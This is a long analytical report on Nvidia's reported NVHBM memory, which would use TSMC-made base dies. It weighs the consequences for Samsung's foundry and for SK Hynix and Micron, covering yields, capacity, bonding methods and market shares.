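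Samsung would have the least evidence about failures because it would see only its own. Nvidia, and to some extent TSMC, could compare failures across all three memory makers. If Nvidia or TSMC told Samsung that the same base die worked in SK Hynix's stacks, Samsung could not check this independently.

### The buyer of the wafers

The accounts of the October report leave out who the buyer would be, whether TSMC would charge per wafer or per working die, and who would pay for wasted DRAM.

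Samsung is the more likely buyer of the base dies. Nvidia's announcement says memory makers will offer NVHBM, which suggests that Samsung would sell the complete stack. In the arrangement that Sean describes as normal for HBM4, the memory maker sells the stack and the foundry wafer is "a second invoice". As the buyer, Samsung would pay for the base dies in advance and recover the cost in the price of the stack. It would also bear the cost of base dies that failed the wafer test, unless TSMC charged only for working ones.

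If Nvidia bought the wafers instead, Samsung would charge only for its DRAM, stacking and testing. Nvidia, as a large TSMC customer, might get a better price or earlier delivery. It would also know what the base die cost, so Samsung could not add a margin to it. But Nvidia would carry the risk of poor wafer yield, and would want compensation from Samsung for any good base dies it damaged.

A fourth company may buy the finished stacks. Patel and colleagues report that Amazon buys HBM directly, rather than through its design partners, to lower its costs. If Amazon bought NVHBM the same way, it would claim against Samsung for a faulty stack, and Samsung would have to recover the cost of any fault in the base die from TSMC or Nvidia.

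## What Samsung gains and gives up

Samsung is the only one of the three memory makers that also runs a foundry for other companies' advanced chips. It can make every chip in an HBM stack itself, including the base die, and it markets this as an advantage over SK Hynix and Micron. If Samsung has accepted Nvidia's requirements, as the Seoul Economic Daily reports, it will give up that advantage for NVHBM but keep it for its other HBM.

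### Base dies from Samsung's own foundry

장 (2026) writes in the ZDNet Korea article *삼성 파운드리, HBM4 확대 총력…4나노 캐파 절반이 '베이스 다이'* that Samsung develops its base dies in two divisions, the foundry and its chip-design division, System LSI. Samsung uses its 4-nanometre process, SF4, for both of its current HBM generations and plans to keep it until HBM5.

| Product | Maker and process of the base die | Status |
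|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | Samsung, 4-nanometre | In mass production since February 2026 |
| HBM4E | Samsung, 4-nanometre | Mass production planned for the first half of 2027 |
| NVHBM | TSMC, 3-nanometre (reported) | No published date |
| HBM5 | Samsung, 2-nanometre | Planned |

*Samsung to use 2nm process for HBM5 base die* (Wang, 2026) links the move to 2 nanometres with the speed of future memory, which places greater demands on the logic and makes heat harder to manage. The 2-nanometre process uses gate-all-around transistors. The gate, which switches the current on and off, surrounds the channel on every side, so less current leaks. TSMC's 3-nanometre process uses older fin-shaped transistors, whose gate covers three sides.

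With its 4-nanometre base die, Samsung's HBM4E already runs at 14 gigabits per second per connection and has reached 16 in testing, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, NVIDIA Deepen Ties as Talks Reportedly Expand to HBM5 Next Year* (2026). Across 2,048 connections, that is 3.6 terabytes per second, or 4.1 at the test speed. NVHBM would reach about the same speed, 4 terabytes per second, if Nvidia's 30% gain is measured against 12-gigabit HBM4E.

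Weak performance by Samsung's base die is therefore an unlikely reason for Nvidia's request. HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordbevételt ért el a Samsung 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026) links to a 7 October story with a headline about Samsung's HBM4E passing Nvidia's qualification. The site is small, so this is weak evidence. If the story is right, Nvidia had approved a Samsung-made base die for standard memory less than two weeks before the news that it wanted a TSMC-made one for NVHBM.

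### Half of the 4-nanometre lines

In September, 장 reported that HBM4 base dies were taking up more than half of Samsung's 4-nanometre capacity. Samsung can process roughly 30,000 wafers a month on that node at its Pyeongtaek site in South Korea, so about 15,000 were going to base dies. One person familiar with the matter put the share at between 50% and 70%, expected it to stay high for the rest of the year, and said the lines were running at full capacity. These figures are unpublished estimates from people in and around the company.

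If 80% of the dies work, 15,000 wafers a month would give Samsung roughly 5.4 million base dies, each the start of one memory stack. Samsung's base die is probably about the same size as SK Hynix's HBM4, which covers about 141 square millimetres. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 450 dies of that size, so 15,000 wafers hold 6.7 million.

Each 12-high stack has one base die and 12 DRAM dies of about the same area. If yields are equal, each base wafer therefore needs about 12 DRAM wafers, so the 15,000 base wafers a month in 장's estimate would need about 180,000 DRAM wafers. For NVHBM, Samsung would give TSMC the base wafers, about one in thirteen of the total, and still make the DRAM wafers itself.

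The base die still matters a great deal to the foundry division, because few customers fill half of a process node. Chen (2026), in *Samsung's HBM4 base die is the foundry weapon*, a July analysis for DIGITIMES, argued that TSMC and Intel could not copy this advantage. Neither company sells HBM, while Samsung's memory division can send its foundry a large, steady order that no competitor can bid for. A steady order also helps engineers improve yield, since every batch of wafers gives them more faults to study.

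However, only the combination of memory and foundry is hard to copy, since TSMC can also make base dies and already does for SK Hynix. Samsung keeps its advantage as long as it chooses who makes the base die, and Nvidia reportedly made that choice for NVHBM.

Journalists did not expect Samsung to use TSMC's process when Nvidia announced NVHBM. Two days after the announcement, Shaik (2026), in *Samsung has an advantage over its rivals to supply NVHBM chips*, wrote that Samsung could win the business ahead of SK Hynix and Micron. 서 (2026), in *엔비디아가 바꾼 HBM 룰…삼성 '수직통합'·SK '개방연합' 격돌*, described a contest between Samsung's "vertical integration" and SK Hynix's "open alliance". Under the terms reported seven weeks after Shaik's article, Samsung would join the same kind of alliance as SK Hynix.

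### Earlier openness to outside foundries

In November 2024, Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung had decided it could produce HBM with TSMC, instead of on its own, if a customer wanted.

Samsung was in a weak position at the time. Its HBM3E had reportedly spent more than a year in Nvidia's qualification tests, amid rumours of disagreements over yield and heat. Its foundry had introduced gate-all-around transistors at 3 nanometres, but yields fell short and customers went elsewhere. TSMC had 62.3% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2024 and Samsung 11.5%. Asia Business Daily interpreted Samsung's reported use of TSMC as an attempt to reassure customers worried about its yields.

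The newspaper also reported that many in the industry believed the offer had ended the deadlock with Nvidia. That explanation is doubtful for the HBM3E tests, because Samsung had already designed that memory and Nvidia was testing finished stacks. A different foundry could have helped only with a later product. The offer may still have improved relations, and a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics & Trade told the newspaper that Nvidia had its own reason to want a third supplier.

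The two companies' known joint work from that period covered only compatibility with TSMC's packaging, and not the base die.

Official statements since then have mentioned memory and foundry work together. In October 2025 NVIDIA (2025) announced that its collaboration with Samsung would extend from HBM and custom solutions to foundry services. TrendForce reported that Samsung's vice chairman, Jun Young-hyun, met Jensen Huang in June 2026 and afterwards listed HBM4E, foundry services and HBM5 as areas for cooperation from 2027. Neither account mentions a TSMC-made base die. Samsung probably hoped to sell Nvidia a complete custom stack, though it has not said so.

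By September, according to Kwon's article, Samsung was keeping both its own foundry and TSMC as options for custom HBM. The October decision would therefore follow Samsung's roughly two-year-old policy of using its own foundry unless a customer insists on another. But Samsung's bargaining position had changed since 2024, because it now had more orders than it could fill.

### The case for accepting

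The best argument for Samsung's decision is that it earns much more from memory than from making chips for others. Its chip division made an operating profit of 106.5 trillion won in the third quarter, 72% of its revenue, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). Memory brought in all of that revenue except 6.4 trillion won, which came from the foundry and System LSI. Samsung does not publish separate profits for those two, but 권 reports that securities analysts believe both are still losing money.

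The value of the base dies can be estimated from 장's wafer count. Suppose a 4-nanometre wafer sells for $10,000, an assumed price. Then

base-die value per quarter = 15,000 wafers × 3 months × $10,000 = $450 million

At the exchange rate in Xinhua's report, this is about 600 billion won, or 0.4% of Samsung's memory revenue. It covers the base dies for all of Samsung's HBM4. If NVHBM replaced a fifth of those stacks, the foundry would lose about 120 billion won a quarter, less than 0.1% of memory revenue. Even if the wafers cost twice as much, Samsung would need only a very small increase in memory sales to be better off.

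But accepting may not bring any such gain soon. Samsung's HBM for 2027 is already sold out, and the company expects memory to stay scarce in 2028. 권 reports that the core dies of HBM4E and HBM5 are larger than earlier ones and need more wiring steps, which will further limit how many Samsung can make. Each core die used in an NVHBM stack is one fewer for another customer's HBM4E. For the next two years, Nvidia's order would mostly change who gets Samsung's memory and at what price.

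Samsung could have refused to use TSMC's process without losing much in the short run. It has signed long-term memory contracts with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more, and aims to have 60% to 70% of its 2030 capacity under such contracts. Its reported acceptance is therefore more interesting than it would have been in 2024, when Samsung badly needed Nvidia's approval.

Samsung is most likely planning for the years after the shortage. If Nvidia's future GPUs use the same technology, as Nvidia says they will, memory with Nvidia's controller could become a large part of the HBM market. A supplier that had stayed out would then have to learn to build and test it while its rivals were already shipping it. Developing a new HBM product takes well over a year, so Samsung cannot wait until the shortage ends to start.

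Samsung's market position gives it another reason. ZDNet Korea reported, in a headline linked from 장's article, that Samsung's share of the HBM market rose sharply to 33% in the second quarter, narrowing SK Hynix's lead. 이데일리's *2027년 HBM 공급물량, 목표가격 협상 완료돼 솔드아웃* (2026) quotes Samsung telling investors that HBM4 sales more than tripled in the third quarter and reached about 60% of its HBM revenue. If sales of its older HBM held steady, total HBM revenue rose by about two-thirds in three months. Samsung believes its share of HBM has caught up with its share of ordinary DRAM, a goal it had set for the second half of the year.

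Samsung is still second to SK Hynix and wants to be first, according to *삼성도 HBM 1년치 완판… 고성능 메모리 ‘초격차’ 달린다* (반, 2026). Overtaking SK Hynix would be hard without a place in every important Nvidia product. The sales figures show how much business Samsung now has to protect, but not that it needs TSMC to compete, because it achieved its recent growth entirely with base dies from its own foundry.

Accepting would also free foundry capacity, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Because core dies are scarce, an NVHBM stack would usually replace another Samsung HBM stack, so Samsung would need one fewer 4-nanometre base die. At the rates assumed above, a million NVHBM stacks would save Samsung about 2,800 wafers.

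Samsung has other uses for the 2,800 wafers. It uses its 4-nanometre process to make the Groq 3, a chip for running AI models, which Nvidia sells under a licensing deal with the chip designer Groq. The chip is so large that only about 64 fit on a wafer, and orders had already exceeded expectations in March, according to TrendForce. The 2,800 wafers would hold about 180,000 of these chips, including defective ones. Samsung told investors in October that it expects demand for its 8-nanometre and smaller processes to exceed capacity, with utilisation above 100%. (A factory can exceed its rated capacity for a while by cutting planned downtime.) Under those conditions, losing a base-die order would not leave machines idle.

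### The case against

陳, the Taiwanese commentator who discussed NVHBM in September, thinks a TSMC-made base die is the most serious structural setback for Samsung's business model. For years Samsung has told customers that it is the only company that can supply all of the memory, the logic chip and the packaging. According to 陳, Nvidia's preference for TSMC excludes Samsung's foundry from the product and ends the appeal of that offer.

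This is overstated, because Samsung's foundry reportedly loses only NVHBM. 장 lists Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD among the companies due to receive more HBM4, and Samsung can still sell a plan that covers all its HBM except one product. The high yield of its HBM4 base die should also appeal to customers for the complete package.

Still, 陳 is right that NVHBM weakens the offer, because the XPU designers NVHBM is meant for are also the most likely buyers of Samsung's custom HBM. The sales figures do not yet reflect this. If Amazon or another such company chooses NVHBM, Samsung may still sell it the DRAM but loses the chance to design and make the base die. By supplying NVHBM, Samsung would help Nvidia win over Samsung's own potential customers. Refusing would not prevent this, however, as long as SK Hynix and Micron took part.

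Samsung's foundry would also miss the chance to make a base die with a full memory controller, which would be good practice for Samsung's later memory products. Those products depend increasingly on logic. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* (2026) describes a plan that ends with zHBM, in which DRAM sits directly on top of the processor. Samsung's memory engineers could learn from working with TSMC, but confidentiality agreements might cover what they learned.

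On the other hand, Samsung may not be able to build zHBM alone. If the DRAM sits on the processor, the memory maker has to work closely with the foundry that makes the processor, which for most leading AI chips is TSMC. Working with TSMC on NVHBM could prepare Samsung's memory division for this, even as its foundry division loses the base-die work.

Lost revenue is the weakest objection, at least for now, because the foundry division has been losing money even while busy. In October 2025, Samsung reported record foundry orders, led by its 2-nanometre process, and much smaller losses, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025). A year later, its advanced lines are full, and analysts still estimate a loss. The division needs better prices, better yields or cheaper factories more than extra orders. Losing the base-die work would hurt more if demand fell and Samsung had spare capacity,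 because the foundry can normally count on orders from Samsung's own memory division.

Other companies deciding whether to trust Samsung's foundry with an important chip might wonder why Samsung's own memory division had gone to TSMC. Samsung can easily answer that Nvidia asked all three suppliers to do so, which is probably true. Nvidia also continues to use Samsung's foundry for other products. Jun said in June that Samsung was making Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its Groq chips on 4- and 8-nanometre processes, and that the partnership extended to the next Groq generation, according to TrendForce. However, some in the industry expected TSMC to win that next chip because of its packaging.

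Samsung's order book shows no sign of damage. The company expects to win more than twice as many 2-nanometre projects in 2026 as in 2025, and expects AI and other high-performance chips to bring in over half of its foundry revenue in 2027. It has also agreed with some customers to develop test chips for its 1.4-nanometre process. HardverFokusz.hu links to an October headline connecting Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, with a 2-nanometre chip from Samsung. But customers would have negotiated most of this business before 18 October, so it is weak evidence of how they reacted to the news.

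Chen offers a reason to expect a mild reaction. Samsung's foundry used to depend on phone chips, but by July its customers and prospects included cloud companies, designers of AI chips and Broadcom. Chen thought the foundry looked like it was "catching overflow from a leading-edge market that has run out of capacity". Customers who came to Samsung because TSMC was full already know that many companies prefer TSMC. Whether they stay will depend on Samsung's yields and deliveries, and on how much capacity TSMC can offer them later.

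The decision looks sound for Samsung as a whole and mildly bad for its foundry division. It would look worse if Samsung's custom HBM failed to attract other customers, because NVHBM would then be the main market for advanced base dies and Samsung's foundry would have no part in it.

### Making NVHBM base dies at 2 nanometres

Samsung's foundry could get some of the work if TSMC ran short of capacity, under a fallback that Reuters relays. Only 黃 gives the process as 2 nanometres.

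Even so, 2 nanometres is a plausible choice. Samsung's 4-nanometre lines are full, and the company will need a 2-nanometre base die for HBM5 in any case. Its engineers could reuse some of the test circuits and TSV designs, although HBM5 may arrange its TSVs differently. Samsung would also offer Nvidia a newer process than its 4-nanometre one, which should reduce the power use and heat of the controller and link.

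The yield of Samsung's 2-nanometre process is a major uncertainty. Samsung told investors that 2-nanometre orders were growing, but 권's summary of the call gives no yield. Samsung announced a record yield for its 4-nanometre HBM4 base die, but this is weak evidence of the 2-nanometre yield because the process is different and most of a standard base die is passive routing, which is easier to make than dense logic.

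Yields quoted for other 2-nanometre chips would need adjusting for size. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of working dies is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D the number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 60% of dies measuring 100 square millimetres work. The same defect rate gives 49% for a base die of 141 square millimetres. A wafer would then supply about 220 good base dies, compared with about 360 at the 80% yield assumed for 4 nanometres. For a million stacks, Samsung would need about 4,600 wafers instead of 2,800.

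That would be expensive but not disastrous, because dies that fail the wafer test waste no DRAM. The true figure could also be better than the formula's estimate, since a defect in an unused or passive area may do no harm.

Capacity may be harder to find. Samsung expects demand to exceed supply for all its processes of 8 nanometres and below, including 2 nanometres. Unless Samsung adds production lines, an NVHBM order would compete with orders from the customers it has just signed. Samsung has begun running the clean room and installing equipment at its first factory in Taylor, Texas, and is considering building more factories. 권 reports no location or schedule for them.

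A 2-nanometre Samsung version would also depart from the single process that Nvidia reportedly wants. The link's analogue circuits would be especially hard to transfer because the transistors would change from fin-shaped to gate-all-around. Nvidia would probably agree to the extra work only if it expected a long shortage at TSMC.

A later generation would suit Samsung's foundry better. If Nvidia designs a successor to NVHBM around HBM5, it will have to lay out a new base die anyway, and Samsung should by then have a 2-nanometre base die of its own. Samsung's foundry could compete for that work from the start, with a yield record that Nvidia could check.

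## What changes for SK Hynix and Micron

SK Hynix and Micron have less to lose than Samsung from a TSMC-made base die, because neither was expected to make its own for HBM4E. SK Hynix has used TSMC since HBM4, and Micron announced in September 2025 that it would do the same from HBM4E. The larger change for both is that Nvidia would design the controller and the link, which would be the same for all three suppliers.

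SK Hynix and Micron do not appear to have commented on Nvidia's reported request. On 19 October, the day after the Seoul Economic Daily's report, *英伟达要生产定制化NVHBM?* (郑, 2026) quoted Samsung's reply that it does not comment on matters involving customers. The article has no reply from either of the other two companies, so their statements about HBM4E are the best guide to their plans.

### SK Hynix's foundries

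SK Hynix and TSMC's 2024 agreement covered HBM4 and advanced packaging. TweakTown's *SK hynix and TSMC to work together with HBM4* describes a three-way collaboration between the product's designer, the foundry and the memory maker, starting with the base die. The partnership was still active in April 2026, when SK Hynix showed HBM4 with a TSMC-made base die at TSMC's technology symposium, according to DIGITIMES's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration*.

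SK Hynix has not named a process for its HBM4E base die. In December 2025, TrendForce relayed a Korea Financial Times report that SK Hynix would use TSMC's 12-nanometre process for mainstream servers and its 3-nanometre process for premium designs. The premium designs were for Nvidia's flagship GPUs and Google's TPUs, the AI accelerators Google designs itself.

In March 2026 the Chosun Daily reported that SK Hynix was considering a 3-nanometre process for HBM4E base dies and 1c DRAM for the core dies. According to TrendForce's account, an industry insider said both 3 and 12 nanometres were possible, because customers set the specifications, but expected most HBM4E base dies to use 3. If so, Nvidia's reported terms match what SK Hynix was already considering. However, a December 2024 report said SK Hynix would use 3 nanometres for HBM4, and the released product used 12.

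The move would save some power. According to TrendForce, TSMC's custom HBM4E base die runs at 0.75 volts, compared with 0.8 volts for the 12-nanometre one. The lower voltage alone cuts switching energy by about 12%. That is far less than SK Hynix gained by leaving its DRAM process, though smaller transistors also save energy in other ways.

### The Intel report

On 31 August 2026, five days after Nvidia announced NVHBM, the South Korean newspaper Herald Business reported that SK Hynix was considering Intel's foundry for some of its base dies, starting with HBM4E (헤럴드경제, *SK하이닉스, 차세대 HBM ‘베이스 다이’ 인텔에도 맡긴다*, 2026). SK Hynix reportedly wanted to have more than one supplier and offer customers more choice.

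Cost was the main motive. According to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026), the newspaper estimated that a TSMC base die for HBM4 costs three to four times as much as an SK Hynix core die. In a stack with 12 core dies, the base die would then account for 20% to 25% of the cost of the chips. The newspaper expected the gap to widen with HBM4E. If the base die cost seven times as much as a core die, its share would be 37%. SK Hynix sells much of its HBM under long-term contracts, so it would be hard to pass such increases on to customers.

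SK Hynix replied that it could not confirm details of its technology plans and that "some of the reports are not true", but did not specify which parts. Hsiao's doubt that a second source would be cheaper also applies here, because SK Hynix would have to pay for another layout and another round of testing.

If Nvidia insists on TSMC, SK Hynix could not use Intel to bargain over the price of NVHBM base dies. But it would sell NVHBM under new terms, and could include the base die's higher cost in the price from the start. The pressure on existing contracts would mainly affect standard HBM4E.

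Two other links between SK Hynix and Intel are easy to confuse with the base-die report, but neither involves Intel making a base die. 헤럴드경제 also reported that SK Hynix was testing EMIB, Intel's method of connecting chips through small silicon bridges, to connect a finished stack to a processor. In September, *SK Hynix, Intel in talks on US production to ease memory crunch* (Wang, 2026) reported talks on a deal that could give SK Hynix its first memory chip manufacturing in the United States.

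SK Hynix's American subsidiary has a team in San Jose that works on base dies with large US customers, according to TrendForce. NVHBM would leave this team with less to do, since Nvidia supplies the most complex circuits. The team's skills would still be useful elsewhere. Kwon reports that the subsidiary has been hiring engineers since August to design logic dies for 3D-stacked DRAM jointly with customers.

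### Micron's move to TSMC

Micron's change of foundry is better documented than SK Hynix's plans because Micron announced it to investors. In Micron's *Fiscal Q4 2025 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks*, dated 23 September 2025, chief executive Sanjay Mehrotra said TSMC would manufacture the HBM4E base die for standard and customised products. Hsiao's roundup listed this among recent developments a year later, but the decision came 11 months before Nvidia announced NVHBM.

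Manish Bhatia, who runs Micron's global operations, confirmed the plan in May 2026. He said Micron's first HBM4E would follow the JEDEC standard and that production would ramp up in 2027, according to TrendForce's *Micron More Upbeat on Outlook, Reportedly Sets 2027 HBM4E Ramp with TSMC* (2026). A custom version such as NVHBM would presumably come later. Neither statement specifies a process node, so the claim that Micron will use 3 nanometres depends on the October report.

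In the same 2025 remarks, Mehrotra listed Micron's 1-beta DRAM, power-efficient design, in-house base die and packaging as the four "key differentiators" behind its HBM4. From HBM4E on, Micron no longer makes the base die. With NVHBM it would also lose much of the design work, leaving the DRAM and the packaging as differentiators.

This could affect profits. Micron expected customised HBM4E to earn higher gross margins than the standard version, and its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) described custom projects as offering "further differentiation opportunities". Bhatia likewise expected customers to pay for the added value of customisation. That reasoning applies when Micron designs something its rivals do not have, but three memory makers would offer the same custom NVHBM part. NVHBM may still sell for more than standard HBM4E because it performs better, but Micron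 would have a weaker claim to the higher price.

Praveen Vaidyanathan, the head of Micron's cloud memory products, told Cutress (2026) in *Q&A with Micron's VP and GM of Memory* that standards help a technology spread because everyone can use it. He said custom HBM is for customers who want more functions and are willing to work with Micron to get them. Nvidia is trying to combine the two approaches.

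### The 1c DRAM requirement

Nvidia also reportedly wants all three suppliers to use sixth-generation DRAM for the core dies. Samsung and SK Hynix call it 1c, and Micron calls its equivalent 1-gamma.

| Maker | Core dies in HBM4 | Core dies in HBM4E | Evidence for HBM4E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 1c | 1c | Samples since May 2026 |
| SK Hynix | 1b | 1c | Samples since June 2026 |
| Micron | 1-beta | 1-gamma | Expected by Bhatia |

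NVHBM reportedly builds on HBM4E, so the requirement matches what each supplier already planned. SK Hynix announced its first HBM4E samples weeks after Samsung. TrendForce, which cites ETNews for the move to 1c, reports that SK Hynix's samples have 12 core dies and are over 20% more power-efficient than HBM4.

SK Hynix and Micron both have experience making sixth-generation DRAM outside HBM. TechInsights' *SK hynix D1c DRAM Node Analysis* examines a 16-gigabit SK Hynix chip made on 1c for ordinary server and computer memory, and describes the process as the basis for HBM4E and HBM5. In September 2025, Micron said it had been the first to ship sixth-generation DRAM and that its 1-gamma process had reached mature yields 50% faster than the previous generation. This experience carries over only partly to HBM core dies, which are harder to make than ordinary DRAM chips because they need TSVs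 and must be thin enough to stack.

No source explains why Nvidia would require 1c core dies. Capacity is one likely reason. According to ETNews, 1c fits more memory cells into the same area, and SK Hynix's HBM4E uses 32-gigabit core dies, which hold a third more than 24-gigabit ones. A stack of twelve holds 48 gigabytes. Lower power is another likely reason, because cooler core dies allow the controller and link to give off more heat. The requirement would also stop a supplier from putting its older core dies on Nvidia's new base die if 1c ran short.

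Such a shortage is possible because the newest DRAM lines also make ordinary memory. In 2025 Micron planned to move other products to 1-gamma, which would free its 1-beta lines for HBM. That arrangement ends with HBM4E, and each 1-gamma wafer Micron uses for NVHBM is one it cannot use for server or phone memory, which has become very profitable.

### How the makers bond their stacks

Nvidia's reported terms cover the base die and the DRAM generation, but not how a supplier joins the dies. SK Hynix joins them differently from Samsung.

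SK Hynix uses mass reflow moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It stacks the dies with small solder bumps between them, then heats the whole stack to melt and join all the bumps at once. Finally, it injects a liquid compound that flows into the gaps between the dies and hardens.

Samsung bonds each layer separately, using a film that softens under heat and pressure and fills the gap. Trade reports generally describe Micron's process as film-based too, but it is unknown what Micron would use for NVHBM.

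Heating the whole stack at once is quick and puts little pressure on the dies, but thin dies can warp in the heat, and the liquid may leave air pockets in narrow gaps. Pressing each die keeps it flat, but takes longer and can damage the die or trap a little film between two contacts.

Stacking more dies makes all of this harder. The JEDEC standard limits stack height, so moving from 12 core dies to 16 requires thinner dies and narrower gaps. According to TweakTown's *SK hynix showcases world's first HBM4*, SK Hynix credited its improved Advanced MR-MUF process and its TSV technology for its 16-die HBM4.

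The bonding method also affects temperature, because heat from the base die has to pass through every layer of compound or film. SK Hynix's compound is generally thought to conduct heat better than the film. In an invented example, 10 watts rise through a stack of 12 core dies, crossing 11 bonding layers between the lowest core die and the top one. If each layer adds 0.10 °C per watt, the lowest die is 11 °C hotter than the top one from this heat alone. At 0.08 °C per watt, the difference is 8.8 °C. Those two degrees could decide whether the DRAM stays below 85 °C, above which it has to refresh more often. With the same base die in every supplier's stack, Nvidia could directly compare how well the stacks carry heat away.

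陳 thinks SK Hynix could lose its lead in bonding to TSMC, which has its own method for joining chips without solder bumps. TSMC would handle the product before and after SK Hynix. But the October report does not suggest that TSMC would stack DRAM, and TSMC's November statement that it would stick to its core foundry business suggests it would not. The risk is remote for NVHBM's first version.

### What the suppliers would still compete on

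An unnamed person in the memory industry told 郑 that the base die is not part of the memory in HBM, and that the memory makers would still produce the core. This plays down the change, since Micron named its base die as one reason for its HBM4's performance, though most of the silicon and most of the difficult manufacturing would stay with the memory makers.

NVHBM would change how memory makers benefit from faster DRAM. In standard HBM, they can advertise faster connections, as Micron did when it claimed over 11 gigabits per second and 2.8 terabytes per second for its HBM4. In NVHBM, Nvidia's link sets the top speed, so core dies that can run faster would not make the stack faster. The maker could instead run them at a lower voltage to save power, or improve yield by accepting dies that would fail at a higher speed.

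Small differences in bonding yield have a large effect on output. A maker whose bonds succeed 99.5% of the time, instead of the 99% assumed earlier, would get 6% more 12-die stacks from the same number of dies.

Volume will probably decide more orders than any of these factors. *Micron* (Liang, 2026) reports that Micron's executives do not expect meaningful new memory supply before 2028. Counterpoint Research also gives 2028 for most new factories, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球DRAM市场营收同比暴增369%* (2026), and finds that customers now care more about securing supply than negotiating price. Vaidyanathan added that each HBM generation takes longer to manufacture than the last, so a maker that shortens its production time can deliver more from the same factory.

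The suppliers would also compete on price, but the price of ordinary DRAM sets a floor. Counterpoint puts the average DRAM price in the third quarter of 2026 at $1.90 per gigabit. A 48-gigabyte stack holds 384 gigabits, worth about $730 at that price. HBM also needs more wafer area per gigabit, so the same wafers could produce more than $730 worth of other memory. A supplier would want more than that for an NVHBM stack, plus the cost of the base die, bonding and testing.

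Filling their lines with other products is currently an attractive alternative to NVHBM for SK Hynix and Micron. HBM revenue nearly doubled in a year, according to Counterpoint, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because sales of ordinary memory grew much faster. The two companies could therefore refuse a poor offer for NVHBM now, but they would have more reason to accept one after the memory shortage ends.

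### Market shares

SK Hynix still had half of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, the latest quarter with published shares for all three companies. The table includes figures for all DRAM because reports sometimes confuse them with HBM figures.

| Measure | Samsung | SK Hynix | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM revenue, first quarter of 2026 | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| HBM revenue, second quarter of 2026 | 33% | 50% | 18% |
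| All DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 37.8% | 28.7% | 20.6% |
| HBM shipments in bits, 2027 forecast | 41% | 39% | Not given |

The HBM revenue shares are Counterpoint's estimates, published by September. The figures for Samsung and SK Hynix are from 권 (2026), *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, and Micron's are from EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%*. The second-quarter shares add up to 101% because of rounding. The DRAM figures are TrendForce's, reported on 1 December by 박 (2026) in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*. The 2027 forecast is from the bank UBS.

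The investment bank Bernstein estimated in October that Samsung had already overtaken SK Hynix in HBM revenue, with $8.7 billion in the third quarter, up 33% from the previous quarter, against SK Hynix's $7.6 billion, up 11%. By those figures, the two were nearly level in the second quarter, with about $6.5 billion for Samsung and $6.8 billion for SK Hynix, whereas Counterpoint had SK Hynix far ahead. Applying Bernstein's growth rates to Counterpoint's shares instead leaves SK Hynix with a clear lead.

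Bernstein used South Korean export statistics for the regions where each company makes or packages its HBM as indirect evidence. In September, Samsung's exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's. Bernstein saw this as a sign of Samsung's strength in HBM4, but the gap looks too large to come from a difference between HBM generations, so the regional data may include other products.

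Samsung said its HBM4 sales more than tripled, to about 60% of its HBM revenue, which allows a partial check of the 33% growth figure. If total HBM revenue grew by only 33%, sales of older HBM must have fallen by more than a quarter, which is plausible while customers switch to HBM4.

The gap has narrowed quickly, whoever led in the third quarter. Counterpoint expects Samsung to become the largest HBM supplier in 2027. UBS does too, though a lead of two percentage points is well within the error of such a forecast.

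### Samsung's DRAM experience and SK Hynix's TSMC experience

Samsung has a head start with 1c. It has made 1c core dies for HBM in volume since February 2026, while SK Hynix began sampling HBM with them in June and Micron has yet to switch. Samsung has therefore had more time to find out which defects appear only after stacking. But NVHBM is unlikely to ship in volume before 2027, and by then SK Hynix should also be making 1c core dies for its standard HBM4E, so Samsung's advantage would be greatest for the first orders.

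陳 argues that SK Hynix's partnership with Nvidia and TSMC puts it in the strongest position. SK Hynix knows how to design around a TSMC base die, test it and trace faults with TSMC's engineers, all of which Samsung would have to learn. But its experience is with a much simpler 12-nanometre die, and Nvidia's controller and link would be new to every supplier.

HBM4 also shows that working with TSMC does not guarantee being first. According to 권, TrendForce reported in June that SK Hynix had trouble aligning the data signals in its HBM4, which delayed customer approval and pushed volume production into the third quarter. The fault could lie in the core dies, the base die or the connection between them. SK Hynix moved some capacity to ordinary DRAM in the meantime. Samsung, which used its own base die, had been shipping HBM4 since February.

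Samsung's HBM4 uses newer DRAM and a more advanced base die than SK Hynix's. Nvidia's reported terms would remove both differences, since every supplier would use sixth-generation (1c) DRAM and the same 3-nanometre process. SK Hynix would therefore be in a better position than it is with HBM4, even though Samsung is further ahead with 1c. SK Hynix would also be competing on bonding, where it has long been strong.

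Micron has the most to learn, because it has not shipped HBM with either a TSMC base die or 1-gamma core dies. It already planned to introduce both with standard HBM4E, so NVHBM would not add either task. Micron is also the smallest of the three suppliers, with 18% of HBM revenue, and a common base die would make it easier for Nvidia to give it a larger share of orders. To fill those orders, Micron would have to take 1-gamma capacity from its other products.

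## TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity and the demand NVHBM would add

TSMC's 3-nanometre lines were already full when the Seoul Economic Daily reported that three memory makers would need them for NVHBM. Making base dies on those lines would leave fewer wafers for processors. The capacity NVHBM would take depends on which accelerators use it and when, and Nvidia has published little about either.

### The accelerators that would use NVHBM

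Nvidia has named one customer for NVHBM but has not specified which chips will use it. In its August announcement, Nvidia wrote that Amazon's Annapurna Labs "will be the first to work on NVHBM", and that its own "future GPUs" will use the same technology. The announcement mentions Trainium4, Amazon's next AI accelerator, only as the first Trainium chip to support NVLink Fusion. Amazon had committed Trainium4 to that programme before Nvidia added NVHBM to it, so the commitment does not show which memory the chip will use. Nafea Bshara, the Annapurna vice president whom Nvidia quotes, spoke of "future AWS infrastructure designs" (AWS is Amazon's cloud business), which does not identify a particular chip.

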